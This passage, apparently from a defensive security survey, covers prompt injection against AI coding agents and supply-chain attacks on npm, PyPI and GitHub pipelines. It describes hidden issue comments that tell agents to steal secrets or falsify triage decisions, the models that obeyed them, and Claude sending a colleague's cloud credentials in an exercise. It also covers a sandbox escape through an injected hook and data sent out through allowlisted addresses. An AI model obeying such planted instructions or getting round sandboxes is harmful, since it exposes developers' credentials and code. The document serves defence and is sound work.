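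The rates in this study also varied widely between experiments. In a separate test of positions within the README, fewer than 10% of agents that opened the file obeyed an instruction at the top. In the main experiment, 31% to 48% did. The paper does not explain the difference.

### A census of hidden text on GitHub

All these researchers planted the attacks themselves. In November 2026, Nakibly and Babo published a count of attacks that other people had planted on GitHub.

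The researchers collected every public GitHub issue and pull request created between June and September 2026, about 95 million items. They added about 48 million issues, pull requests and comments from August 2025 onwards, taken from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. They searched these 142.7 million items for comments that GitHub does not display. Language models picked out the comments that seemed to address AI agents. The researchers then removed text that came from projects' own templates and reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand.

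Researchers found 2,281 items with hidden text for AI agents, but only 43 were attacks. Two thirds of the items came from projects coordinating their own agents, for example with a marker that told other agents to leave an issue alone. The other non-attacks restricted agents or influenced what they wrote, such as the language of a code review.

Most of the attackers chose their targets carefully. Of the 43 attacks, 24 were aimed at an agent that the project itself ran: 17 at agents that sort issues, five at pipeline agents and two at code-review agents. Nineteen were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, including four in the Gemini CLI repository. Nine attacks used the real names of the agent's tools or output fields, which the attacker must have looked up in the project's workflow. The average of one attack in 3.3 million items is therefore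 a poor measure of the risk to a prominent project with a public issue agent.

The most common aim, in 19 attacks, was to steal the agent's secrets. Another 16 tried to get the agent to do the attacker a favour, and eight tried to falsify its decision, such as by having it approve an issue it was supposed to screen. One account was responsible for 11 of the 43 attacks. On one day, it filed the same issue in 11 of its own repositories, telling any agent that worked on it to star the account's projects. Security researchers may have carried out some of the other attacks, since six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works. Nakibly and Babo counted them anyway, because those services can receive real secrets.

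On 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with the hidden text intact, and only one of the targeted projects had removed an attack. Maintainers had closed some of the issues, but agents can still read the text of a closed issue.

The researchers also examined the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories. They found two distinct attacks, and each also appeared in a renamed copy of its repository. They found none in 250,000 READMEs from newly created repositories.

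### Attacks that the census does not count

A search for hidden comments finds attackers who write to a project from outside, but it misses the Miasma worm, which used stolen tokens to commit files directly, in places the census did not cover. SafeDep catalogued 808 malicious commits in that one campaign, almost 19 times the number of attacks in the census.

The census also excludes visible text and altered packages and extensions. The January 2026 attack on Cline's issue agent was in an issue's title, so it would not have counted even if the researchers had collected it. The census probably undercounts comments too, because GH Archive no longer records most of GitHub. In August 2026, the archive held only about 2% of the issues the researchers had collected themselves.

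Even a complete count of poisoned items would be a poor estimate of the number of victims, because some items reach far more victims than others. A hidden comment in an issue reaches the few agents that read the issue, while the malicious Nx packages led to more than 1,400 public repositories of stolen data within hours. Nakibly and Babo found that attacks through hidden text are rare in the places they searched, but that does not show that poisoned development environments are rare.

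### Replaying the real attacks

Nakibly and Babo then tested whether the 43 attacks would have worked. They gave each one to five models: Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra from OpenAI. Each model acted as the kind of agent the attacker had targeted. The researchers simulated its tools, which let them record the actions it requested without carrying them out.

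Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, complied with eight of the 43 attacks (19%), while the other four complied with none. Seven of Luna's eight failures occurred when it was acting as an issue-sorting agent. It was most vulnerable to attempts to falsify a decision, complying with four of eight. Issue sorting runs on every new issue, so projects have good reason to use a small, cheap model for it. That makes Luna a likely choice for the most exposed job, even though it was the most vulnerable model tested.

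Some of the resistance consisted of returning no answer, which Opus did for 22 of the 43 items and Sonnet for 16. That blocks the attack, but it also means an outsider can stop the agent from handling an issue.

When the researchers removed the hidden comments and repeated the test, no model carried out any of the attackers' actions. Removing all hidden comments would also delete the markers that many projects use to coordinate their agents. Nakibly and Babo recommend removing only the hidden comments written by outsiders.

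The replay tested only 43 attacks, so a result of 19% is compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 33%, and a result of zero with a true rate of up to about 8%. The researchers also looked at only one response from each model, so they judged multi-step attacks by the first step alone.

### What the AI companies report

AI companies publish their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. According to VentureBeat, in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, prompt injection in a coding environment succeeded 0% of the time across 200 attempts, even without additional safeguards. Against an agent that operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

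Repeated attempts thus made the attack on the graphical interface more than four times as likely to succeed. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 17.8% per attempt, that would be 98% after 20 attempts. The reported rate was still below 80% after 200, so this assumption does not hold. Presumably the attack worked within a few attempts in some test scenarios and kept failing in others. Testers therefore cannot use a single-attempt rate to predict how often a persistent attacker will succeed, and have to measure repeated attempts directly.

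Some tests also use adaptive attackers, who change their approach based on what the model does. Digital Applied (2026) reports the coding results from the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5. With 200 attempts in each scenario, adaptive attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The risk this implies depends on what the percentage counts. If 0.41% were the chance of success for each independent attempt, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time. If it were the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the same attacker would almost always fail.

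Anthropic says Mythos 5 resists attacks on agents roughly as well as Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. It also reports that Mythos 5 had the best result up to then on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. In another card, Anthropic lists a live bug bounty among its tests, in which outsiders look for attacks that work.

OpenAI updated its card for GPT-5.6 on 3 August 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that instructions hidden in content succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against Sol. The tests covered more than coding, since the hidden instructions could also arrive in emails and web pages.

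Luna followed hidden instructions least often of the three models in OpenAI's tests, yet it was the only model that complied with any of the attacks in Nakibly and Babo's replay. Terra did slightly worse than Luna in OpenAI's tests but resisted all 43 real attacks in the replay. A model's average over a company's own set of attacks is evidently a weak guide to how it will behave in a particular job.

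These are not the newest models. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 for prompt injection in September. The contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that the November card for Mythos 5.2 also has a section on prompt injection.

Attackers can realistically make repeated attempts against coding agents. An outsider can open one issue after another until a pipeline agent follows an instruction in one of them. A single planted file gives the attacker another chance each time a session loads it. If an instruction in the file worked in 1% of sessions and 1,000 sessions loaded it, the attacker could expect about ten successes.

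### Why 84%, 45% and 19% do not form a trend

In order of publication, the best-known figures fall from 84% to 45% to 19%. It would be a mistake to conclude that attacks are becoming less effective, because each figure measures something different:

| Figure | What the agent encountered | Agent and task | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% (Liu and colleagues) | Instructions in a rule file, worded by the researchers | Cursor in Auto mode, refactoring code | The agent ran at least part of the expected command |
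| 45% (Zhu and colleagues) | Code in a test file | Codex with GPT-5.4, running tests | The data reached the researchers' server |
| 19% (Nakibly and Babo) | Hidden comments by real attackers | GPT-5.6 Luna, mostly sorting issues | The model requested all or part of the attacker's action in its first response |

Each figure is also the highest in its set. AIShellJack's lowest rate was 41%. CIPR's rate averaged about 23% over all four tasks, and the replay's rate averaged under 4% over all five models.

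Whether an attack works depends partly on where the malicious request appears, even when the model and the attacker's goal stay the same. In the GitInject tests on build pipelines, most models followed a malicious request in an instruction file but refused it in a pull request description.

Measuring whether agents are improving requires running the same test on different models, and two such comparisons gave different results. In Anthropic's coding tests, the success rate of adaptive prompt injection fell from 2.09% with Opus 4.8 to 0.41% with Fable 5. In CIPR, Codex did no better with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4. The models come from different companies, but the type of attack may also explain the contrast. Training can teach a model to ignore planted instructions, but the attack in CIPR didn't use any. It succeeded when the agent ran the project's tests, as the developer had asked.

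## What can provenance and build-integrity checks prove?

A model that ignores every planted instruction will still install an altered package if the project needs it. Integrity checks compare the software that arrives with a record of what should have arrived, so they don't depend on the model's judgement. How much a match proves depends on the record.

### What each check establishes

A content hash is a short number calculated from every byte of a file. If a developer recorded a package's hash last month and today's download has the same hash, the two files are identical. The match doesn't show who made the file or whether it was safe last month.

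A lock file extends this to a whole project. It lists the exact version and hash of every dependency, including indirect ones, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. The April 2026 *Incident Report* from PyPI, Python's package registry, warns that a list of version numbers without hashes is not a lock file. Even a proper lock file can't protect the first installation of a package. When an agent adds a missing package, the installer records the hash of whatever the registry supplies, malicious or not.

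Pipelines also need to pin the outside actions they run. Workflows often request an action by a version tag, a label that the action's owner can move from one commit to another. In March 2025 an attacker moved the version tags of tj-actions/changed-files, a widely used GitHub action, to a malicious commit that exposed the secrets of the pipelines running it. Workflows that requested the action by tag ran the malicious code even though nobody had edited them, while those that named an earlier commit by its hash kept running the old code. PyPI recommends commit hashes for this reason. The software also has to check that what it received matches the pin, which coding agents failed to do in the Plugin4Shell flaw.

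A digital signature shows that whoever held a particular private key approved the file's exact bytes. Maintainers once had to guard such keys for years, and users had to find out which key belonged to whom. Sigstore, a free public signing service, ties signatures to identities. The signer proves an identity, such as that of a particular GitHub pipeline, and Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that expires within minutes. A public log called Rekor permanently records the signing. Anyone can then see which identity signed a file, but an attacker who takes over that identity can also sign files with it.

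A provenance attestation adds a record of the repository, commit, build system and steps that produced the file. The usual format comes from in-toto, an open-source project for recording how software is made. An in-toto statement has a subject, which identifies the file by its hash, and a predicate, which contains the claims about that file. For build provenance, the predicate usually follows SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification. An npm package's provenance attestation, for example, is an in-toto statement with a SLSA predicate and a Sigstore signature.

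If a build is reproducible, anyone who builds the same source with the same tools gets the same file, byte for byte. An independent party can rebuild the package and compare hashes. A match shows that the published package corresponds to the source, without having to trust the original build machine. But the check doesn't detect malicious code in the source itself, and many builds aren't reproducible, for instance because they write the current time into the file.

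With trusted publishing, the registry checks a package's source before users can install it. A maintainer registers a repository and a workflow's filename with npm as the permitted source of a package. On each run, the workflow gets a signed identity token from GitHub and exchanges it with npm for publishing rights that last only minutes, so the maintainer no longer has to store a publishing token that someone could steal. npm has offered this since July 2025 and automatically generates provenance for packages published this way. After the Shai-Hulud worm infected hundreds of npm packages that September, GitHub said it would promote trusted publishing and limit the remaining publishing tokens to seven days, according to ReversingLabs.

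### The levels of SLSA

The current SLSA specification, version 1.2 (SLSA, 2025), came out in November 2025 and added a source track, which covers how people write, review and manage code. The older build track covers how a platform turns the code into a package.

| Level | Build track | Source track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record exists of how the build happened | The code is in a version-control system |
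| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record | The platform preserves the history and records who changed what, and when |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing secrets away from them | The platform continuously enforces the organisation's own rules on protected branches |
| 4 | (None) | Two trusted people must agree to every change on a protected branch |

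SLSA's *Build* describes Level 1 provenance as trivial to forge, so it mainly helps prevent mistakes. Level 2 protects against tampering after the build, and Level 3 protects against tampering during it. No build level covers the quality or intent of the source code.

The source levels apply to a branch from when an organisation starts enforcing the rules, and SLSA's *Source* makes no claims about earlier revisions. If the organisation switches a rule off, it has to start again from a new revision. The rules on history also forbid moving or deleting release tags, and the tj-actions attack exploited tags that could be moved.

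SLSA (2025) reported that the project had deferred a two-party review requirement because members couldn't agree on whether to include it. A project with a single maintainer can't meet this requirement, however careful that maintainer is.

### Checking a package against its attestation

Suppose a coding agent wants to install a new version of a date library, and the developer's organisation runs a verifier before each installation. Someone has already specified the expected build details: the library's official repository, GitHub's hosted build machines, the usual release workflow and the main branch.

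1. **File.** The verifier calculates the package's hash and compares it with the subject of the attestation. If they differ, the attestation belongs to another file.
2. **Signature.** The verifier checks the signature, the certificate and the entry in the public log. A valid result shows which pipeline identity signed the statement and that nobody has edited it since.
3. **Builder.** The attestation should name GitHub's hosted machines. A build on someone's laptop would fail here.
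4. **Repository.** The attestation should name the official repository. An impostor package fails this comparison, because its author can't get an attestation for a repository they don't control.
5. **Commit and branch.** The commit should come from the main branch, where the project's review rules apply. If the organisation has itself reviewed a particular commit, the verifier can require that exact one.

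The expected values have to come from somewhere other than the package. An attacker who publishes an impostor package also writes its description page, so the attestation and the page will match.

Real attacks produce different results:

| How the attacker released the code | Valid attestation? | Expected repository and builder? | Expected branch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen registry token, outside the pipeline | No | – | – |
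| New workflow on a throwaway branch | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compromised release pipeline | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malicious change merged into the source | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### A release made with a stolen token

The malicious versions of Nx and Cline had no provenance, because the attackers uploaded them directly with npm tokens. The same thing happened to LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, on PyPI. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* points out that LiteLLM's source on GitHub was clean throughout, so a developer who audited only the repository would not have found the malicious code.

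In such cases, a verifier catches the attack only if it treats a missing provenance attestation as a failure. It can't reasonably require an attestation from every package, since the registries accept packages without them. But it can reject a version that lacks one if the previous versions had it.

Microsoft (2026) found that when the Miasma worm spread from an infected pipeline to other packages, it republished them with forged SLSA provenance made through Sigstore. A verifier that checks only for a valid signature could accept such a package. If the attestation named the infected pipeline instead of the package's own, comparing the attested repository with the package's repository would expose the forgery.

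### A compromised release pipeline

On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages belonging to TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries. It took them six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The worm in those packages then spread to more than 170 others, including some from the AI company Mistral.

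The attack started with a pull request from a fork, which ran a workflow that used the risky pull_request_target trigger. The attacker's code planted altered files in the repository's cache, and the release workflow later restored them. Khan had described the same weakness at Cline. Once running in the release workflow, the code took the workflow's identity token from memory and published the packages. According to the software company Appwrite, TanStack's post-mortem compares this last step to the tj-actions attack.

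The resulting attestations were valid. SLSA (2026) explains that they correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, and that nobody could have distinguished them from the attestations on legitimate releases. Every comparison in the date library example would have passed.

Several news reports said the packages met Build Level 3, but npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. Level 3 requires the platform to prevent one build from planting files in a cache that another build uses or reaching the secrets that sign the provenance. SLSA concludes that a Level 3 platform would have stopped this attack. SLSA is judging its own standard, but the conclusion follows from the requirements because the attack depended on the shared cache. SLSA also concedes that its levels don't cover the unsafe trigger, which could let an attacker steal publishing credentials in other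 ways. On GitHub, a project can work towards Level 3 by using a shared release workflow that its own developers don't write, but users then have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

Both workflow runs that published malicious packages failed because a test caught a problem, but the packages were already out. An alert for releases from failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes. An independent rebuild on separate machines, without the poisoned cache, would also have produced files that differed from the published ones, if the build was reproducible.

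### How the Red Hat packages got valid attestations

Miasma's first known packages appeared on 1 June 2026, four days before the worm reached Microsoft's repositories. The attackers published more than 90 malicious versions of 32 packages for the web interface of a Red Hat cloud console. Two closer reconstructions show that they used their own publishing workflow, although Microsoft wrote that they had used Red Hat's legitimate one.

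Wiz's *Miasma* (2026) traces the releases to a Red Hat employee's GitHub account. Someone used it to push commits to new branches, where no review rule applied. The commits contained a small workflow that requested a publishing identity from GitHub and released the altered packages. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains why npm accepted this identity. npm checks the organisation, the repository and the workflow's filename against the maintainer's settings, but does not check the branch or the workflow's content. The attackers had given their workflow the same filename as the real one.

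The real release workflow never ran. The protection on the main branch held, but the attackers didn't need that branch. They used throwaway branches, and the nine that BoostSecurity recovered had each existed for between 1 and 73 seconds.

The attestations were therefore genuine and accurate. The one for version 3.6.1 of a package called types lists the throwaway branch, and the entry remains in Sigstore's public log. A verifier that checked the branch would have rejected the package, but the usual check only confirms that the provenance is from the right repository.

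A maintainer can close this gap with a GitHub environment, a setting that restricts which branches may run a release job. npm can require the environment's name, and GitHub then enforces the branch rule. BoostSecurity infers that the Red Hat packages had no such requirement because releases from arbitrary branches succeeded. PyPI's trusted publishing works the same way, and the safer setup is optional on both registries.

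The account theft also started in a development environment. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), last updated in July, attributes the theft to a malicious VS Code extension. Red Hat found no released product that contained the altered packages.

An attacker who compromises a developer's account can publish a malicious package through trusted publishing if the developer can push a branch and the registry doesn't restrict which branch may publish, as the Red Hat case shows. For such projects, Mozilla.ai is wrong to say that trusted publishing eliminates the stolen-token attack entirely and that a compromised account can't publish a malicious package if releases go only through the pipeline. Khan told BoostSecurity that trusted publishing "just turns GitHub PATs [personal access tokens] into the new npm token."

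*Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in September on another compromised npm package with valid trusted-publishing provenance.

### Publishing through an abandoned repository name

The attackers in the Red Hat case needed a maintainer's account. In October, Zorz (2026) reported in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that the company Bloom Security had found a way to publish other people's packages without stealing anything.

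npm stored the trusted repository by its name, which consists of the owner and the project. Names can become free when a maintainer renames, moves or deletes a repository. GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token, but npm did not compare the number. Anyone who registered an abandoned name and added a workflow with the right filename could therefore publish the package. Bloom confirmed this with a package and repositories of its own.

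If an attacker registered a project's old repository name, a release built there would carry a valid attestation for that name. A verifier set to check for the old name would accept the release, but one set to check for the project's new address or the repository's permanent ID number would reject it.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined downloads a month. It excluded the popular repositories whose names GitHub already retires. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), the attack worked only if the trusted repository had never published a version of the package.

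Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. A new trusted-publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. Zorz notes that GitHub did not say whether it had also tied older configurations that had already been used to publish to permanent identities. Bloom doesn't know whether anyone exploited the flaw. According to BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats*, GitHub has also added permanent numbers to the main identity field in new repositories' identity tokens, so that the next owner of a recycled name can't obtain the old identity.

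Coding agents increase exposure to flaws like this because they install so many packages. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting indirect dependencies (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*). Bloom sells protection against this risk, and its estimates come from its own customers' data. Bloom also blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages, which was vulnerable to takeover but not necessarily malicious.

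### A malicious change in the source

If a maintainer merges a malicious change, the release pipeline builds it as it would any other. The attestation names the right repository, builder and branch, and an independent rebuild gives the same result. Build provenance still helps afterwards, because it records the commit behind each release, so investigators can find every release that contains the change.

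The source track is the part of SLSA that applies here. At Level 4, two trusted people must agree to the final version of each change, so an attacker with one stolen account can't change a protected branch alone. The record of that agreement doesn't prove that the two people understood the code, since they may have read only a summary. An attacker can influence that summary, as in NVIDIA's demonstration with Codex. SLSA also requires the platform to show reviewers a readable comparison of the old and new text, but GitHub's comparison did not display the hidden characters in the Rules File Backdoor at the time.

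Coding agents also complicate the two-person review requirement. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so two humans have to review a change that an agent submits under its own account. If the agent uses its developer's account, the developer counts as the author and one other reviewer is enough, even if the developer has never read the code.

An organisation may exempt a "trusted robot" from review, such as GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes dependency updates. SLSA requires that no one acting alone can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent that reads issues from strangers would be hard to reconcile with the spirit of this rule, since their text can change what it writes. The exemption also has to depend on an authenticated account rather than the author field, which the attacker forged in Florescu's repositories to imitate GitHub's automation.

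### Why instruction files and settings escape build provenance

Build provenance describes the output of a build. An agent reads AGENTS.md or a hook setting directly from the cloned repository, before any build runs, so no build attestation covers it. Git identifies every commit by a hash, but the hash only shows that the developer's copy matches the one on the server. If an attacker pushed a malicious hook setting to the server, the developer's copy will contain it too.

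While the Red Hat attackers were still publishing malicious npm packages, they also pushed hidden malware to branches that developers were working on. By the evening of the same day, they had added a Claude Code hook and a VS Code task to start it. BoostSecurity points out that npm's removal of the packages did not remove these files. Red Hat confirms that the attackers altered configuration files to infect other developers who opened the folders.

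Unlike an author's name alone, a signature shows that the holder of a particular key made the commit. Miasma's commits usually carried forged names, so a repository rule against unsigned commits would have made many of its pushes harder. The rule would help less against malware on the developer's own machine, because the malware may be able to use the signing key.

Required review stops a single account from adding a hook to a protected branch. Other branches usually have no such rule, and Miasma often used those branches. SLSA's source attestations may not cover unprotected branches, so they give little assurance to an agent that opens a colleague's unfinished work on one.

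On GitHub, a project can list paths in a file called CODEOWNERS and require the people named there to approve changes to those paths. SafeDep observed that most review workflows ignore the folders where coding tools keep their settings, and these ownership rules can bring those folders under review. The list needs to include instruction files, hooks, editor settings and workflow files. It also needs to include CODEOWNERS itself, because otherwise an attacker could remove the rule first.

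### Waiting before adopting a new version

Valid provenance can't show that a new version is harmless. PyPI, like Kurmi after the Nx attack, recommends a waiting period, or dependency cooldown, before an installer accepts new versions, and gives three days as an example. When PyPI published this guidance, the Python installer uv already supported cooldowns, and the standard installer, pip, was due to support them in version 26.1.

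A three-day wait before installing new releases would have blocked two attacks on Python packages in early 2026. PyPI reports that it quarantined the malicious versions of LiteLLM 2 hours and 32 minutes after their upload, and those of telnyx after 3 hours and 42 minutes.

The LiteLLM case also provides a rare estimate of how many installations use pins. People and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates, based on LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, that 40–50% of installations were unpinned and fetched the newest version. The share may differ a lot for other packages.

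If everyone waited, fewer people would run a new version early enough to notice a problem. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from users. Mozilla.ai, citing the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, writes that the attack was discovered only because a bug in the malware crashed a machine. But security researchers also scan new releases without installing them in real projects. Reports from PyPI's trusted reporters triggered an automatic quarantine of telnyx. A waiting period gives researchers time to find malware, though it does little against malware that they can't recognise and that stays inactive for weeks.

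Dependabot and Renovate, which update dependencies automatically, skip the wait for security fixes by default. Developers can override the wait for a single installation, and so can an agent that is trying to get past a failed build. An organisation can prevent this by enforcing the wait on a private package mirror that the agent can't reconfigure and making the agent install only from there.

npm now offers a delay on the publisher's side as well. With staged publishing, a release waits until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication, which BoostSecurity believes would have stopped the automated Red Hat releases. Since September 2026, maintainers can approve a staged release only after a malware scan has finished, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). Staged publishing is optional, and BoostSecurity expects only a small share of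 maintainers to turn it on.

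## What does isolating the agent prevent?

A package can match its provenance record exactly and still be malicious. Isolation limits the damage by restricting what a running program can access, regardless of who wrote it or how the model evaluates it.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise in which defences inside the model failed. In February 2026, a researcher at the company emailed a colleague an ordinary-looking request with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. One of the prompt's setup steps was to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. As with the Nx malware, the model received the instructions as its user's own request. Anthropic concludes that only limits on which files and network addresses the agent can access will stop this kind of attack.

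### Files, addresses, credentials and lifetime

Limits on reading files protect secrets, and limits on writing them stop a program from leaving behind something that later runs with fewer restrictions, such as an altered terminal start-up file. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why file limits and network limits depend on each other. An agent with an open network connection can send out any key it can read, and one that can write anywhere can tamper with the system until it escapes the sandbox and gains network access.

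Most network limits use an allowlist, a list of permitted addresses. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox and checks each requested address against the list.

It is safest to keep credentials out of the agent's environment. If the agent needs one, developers can give it a credential that expires soon and works for only one repository. Claude Code can also mask a credential by giving the command a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value in requests to approved addresses. A stolen placeholder is useless, but malicious code can still make requests through the proxy while it runs. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to hide, so developers have to name each one.

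Discarding the machine after each task removes whatever an attacker installed on it, such as the SSH key that the malicious Claude Code extension left behind. It doesn't recover stolen data or clean anything the session saved elsewhere.

### Where agents run by default

An operating-system sandbox restricts a program on the developer's own machine. Claude Code and Codex both use the built-in Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. These sandboxes start quickly, but the developer's files are still on the same disk, and only the sandbox's rules prevent a command from accessing them.

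A container has its own files and can access the developer's folders only if someone shares them with it. It still shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with its host, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape the container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and Anthropic rates a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation. A vendor-hosted agent runs its commands in a container or virtual machine supplied by the vendor, never on the developer's laptop.

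The vendors' documentation from June to November 2026 gives these defaults:

| Agent | Where its commands run | Network | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, local | Directly on the machine; the sandbox is off until someone turns it on | With the sandbox on, no address is allowed at first | Commands can read most files, including keys |
| Codex, local | In an operating-system sandbox that can write only to the workspace | Off | Users can make chosen files unreadable |
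| Claude Code, cloud | In a virtual machine | Allowlist | The GitHub token stays outside the machine |
| Codex, cloud | In a container | Off once setup ends | OpenAI removes configured secrets once setup ends |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | In a temporary environment that GitHub destroys after the session | Allowlist | Access to one repository; none of the pipeline's usual secrets |

The agents' default settings differ most when they run locally. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts in a sandbox without network access and asks for approval before going beyond either limit. Claude Code's users have to turn the sandbox on. Even then, Claude Code runs commands outside the sandbox if a required component is missing or the computer runs Windows natively, unless an administrator has configured it to refuse to start. Copilot's command-line program relies mainly on permission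 prompts, according to GitHub's *Application card*.

Putting one kind of isolation inside another can weaken the inner one. An agent's own sandbox may need privileges that a container doesn't grant. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that the sandbox may then turn off silently or leave environment variables exposed.

### A hostile install script on a laptop and in a container

Suppose an agent installs a package whose install script steals credentials. On the developer's laptop, with no sandbox, the script has the same access as the developer.

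Suppose the agent's commands run in a disposable container that holds only the project and one GitHub token. The token expires after an hour and works only for this repository. The harness runs outside the container, so the agent's own login is also kept outside. A proxy allows connections only to GitHub and the package registry.

| Within the script's reach | On the laptop | In the container |
|---|---|---|
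| SSH keys | All the developer's keys | None |
| Cloud credentials | Any in files or environment variables | None |
| GitHub access | Everything the developer's token allows | One repository, for up to an hour |
| Package-registry token | Present if the developer publishes packages | None |
| The agent's own login | Present | None |
| Source code | Every project on the disk | This project |

The script first searches the disk. On the laptop, it finds most of what the table lists. In the container, it finds the GitHub token and any secrets left in the project's files.

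The script then tries to send its findings to the attacker's server. Nothing stops it when it runs on the laptop, but in the container the proxy refuses the connection. However, the proxy's allowlist includes GitHub, and the script has a GitHub token, so it could write the findings to the project's repository. If the repository is public, anyone could read them there.

A malicious script might persist by scheduling itself to run again or adding a login key. This can work for months on a developer's laptop, but in the agent's container it lasts only until the task ends.

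Finally, the script may try to spread to other repositories, as Miasma did. The container's token can't create a repository or write to any other project. The attacker can still get this project's code and up to an hour of access to its repository, and the script can still alter the code the agent is working on.

Hosted agents are less well protected during setup, when projects usually install their dependencies. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that setup scripts in Codex's cloud service have full internet access, and that the environment's configured secrets are present only during setup. A malicious install script that runs then has access to both the secrets and the internet. GitHub's agent firewall doesn't cover setup steps either. Projects that use these services have good reason to pin whatever setup installs and to keep secrets out of setup where they can.

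### CVE-2026-25725

An earlier version of Claude Code's Linux sandbox let commands write to the project's `.claude` folder but made the settings files in it read-only. However, it protected one of these files, `settings.json`, only if the file existed when Claude Code started. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) explains that malicious code in the sandbox could create the missing file and add a hook to it. The hook would then run outside the sandbox, with the developer's full permissions, the next time the developer started Claude Code.

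The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE rates the flaw as high severity in its entry *CVE-2026-25725* (2026). Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.2, and a 6 February assessment in MITRE's record lists no known exploitation.

The technology that enforced the list of protected files worked, but the list itself was flawed. Many projects have no settings file, so the gap existed in ordinary sessions. Claude Code now puts an empty read-only placeholder wherever a protected file is missing and removes it when the command finishes. Users and projects can't exempt individual protected files. The only way to lift the protection is to turn off file isolation altogether, and Claude Code ignores any project setting that would do that.

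A list of forbidden files is hard to complete. Anthropic also offers a separate sandbox runtime, a program that puts a whole process in a sandbox. On Linux, it builds its list of forbidden files only at launch, so the list doesn't cover such files in a repository that the agent creates later in the session. Anthropic advises users to review them after an unattended run. NVIDIA recommends a broader rule that blocks all writes to any agent's configuration files.

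### Allowed addresses that carry data out

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, ran in a virtual machine, and a proxy limited its connections to an allowlist of addresses. The list had to include Anthropic's servers for the product to work. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could give Claude hidden instructions and the attacker's own key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

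Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because it lets an attacker do anything a program can do at that address. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations. The new proxy accepts only requests to Anthropic's servers that carry the session's own token, so the attacker's key no longer works.

The same problem affects addresses that coding agents need more often. Anthropic warns that allowing access to github.com can let stolen data out, since anyone can have an account there. Codex's preset list for common dependencies includes github.com and dozens of other domains, including the main package registries. The security company PromptArmor says in *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* that researchers have shown data can leave through several addresses in the preset.

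Administrators can limit how an agent uses an allowed website. Codex's cloud service can restrict the agent to the types of request that normally only fetch information. This blocks ordinary uploads, but a program can still send out a small amount of data by including it in the address it requests. GitHub's firewall can allow a single folder of a website instead of the whole site. Claude Code's proxy normally checks only the name of the requested server and doesn't look inside encrypted traffic, so Anthropic warns that a program may be able to disguise its real destination. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may get past its firewall.

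An allowlist still blocks a script that sends everything to a single server run by the attacker, as a lot of credential-stealing malware does. It is harder to stop an attacker who knows which addresses the victim's agent can use.

### Programs that run outside the sandbox

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers the shell commands the model runs and any programs those commands start. Hooks, local tool servers and several helper programs run outside it with the developer's full access. The sandbox would therefore not have restricted Miasma's session-start hook once the developer had trusted the folder.

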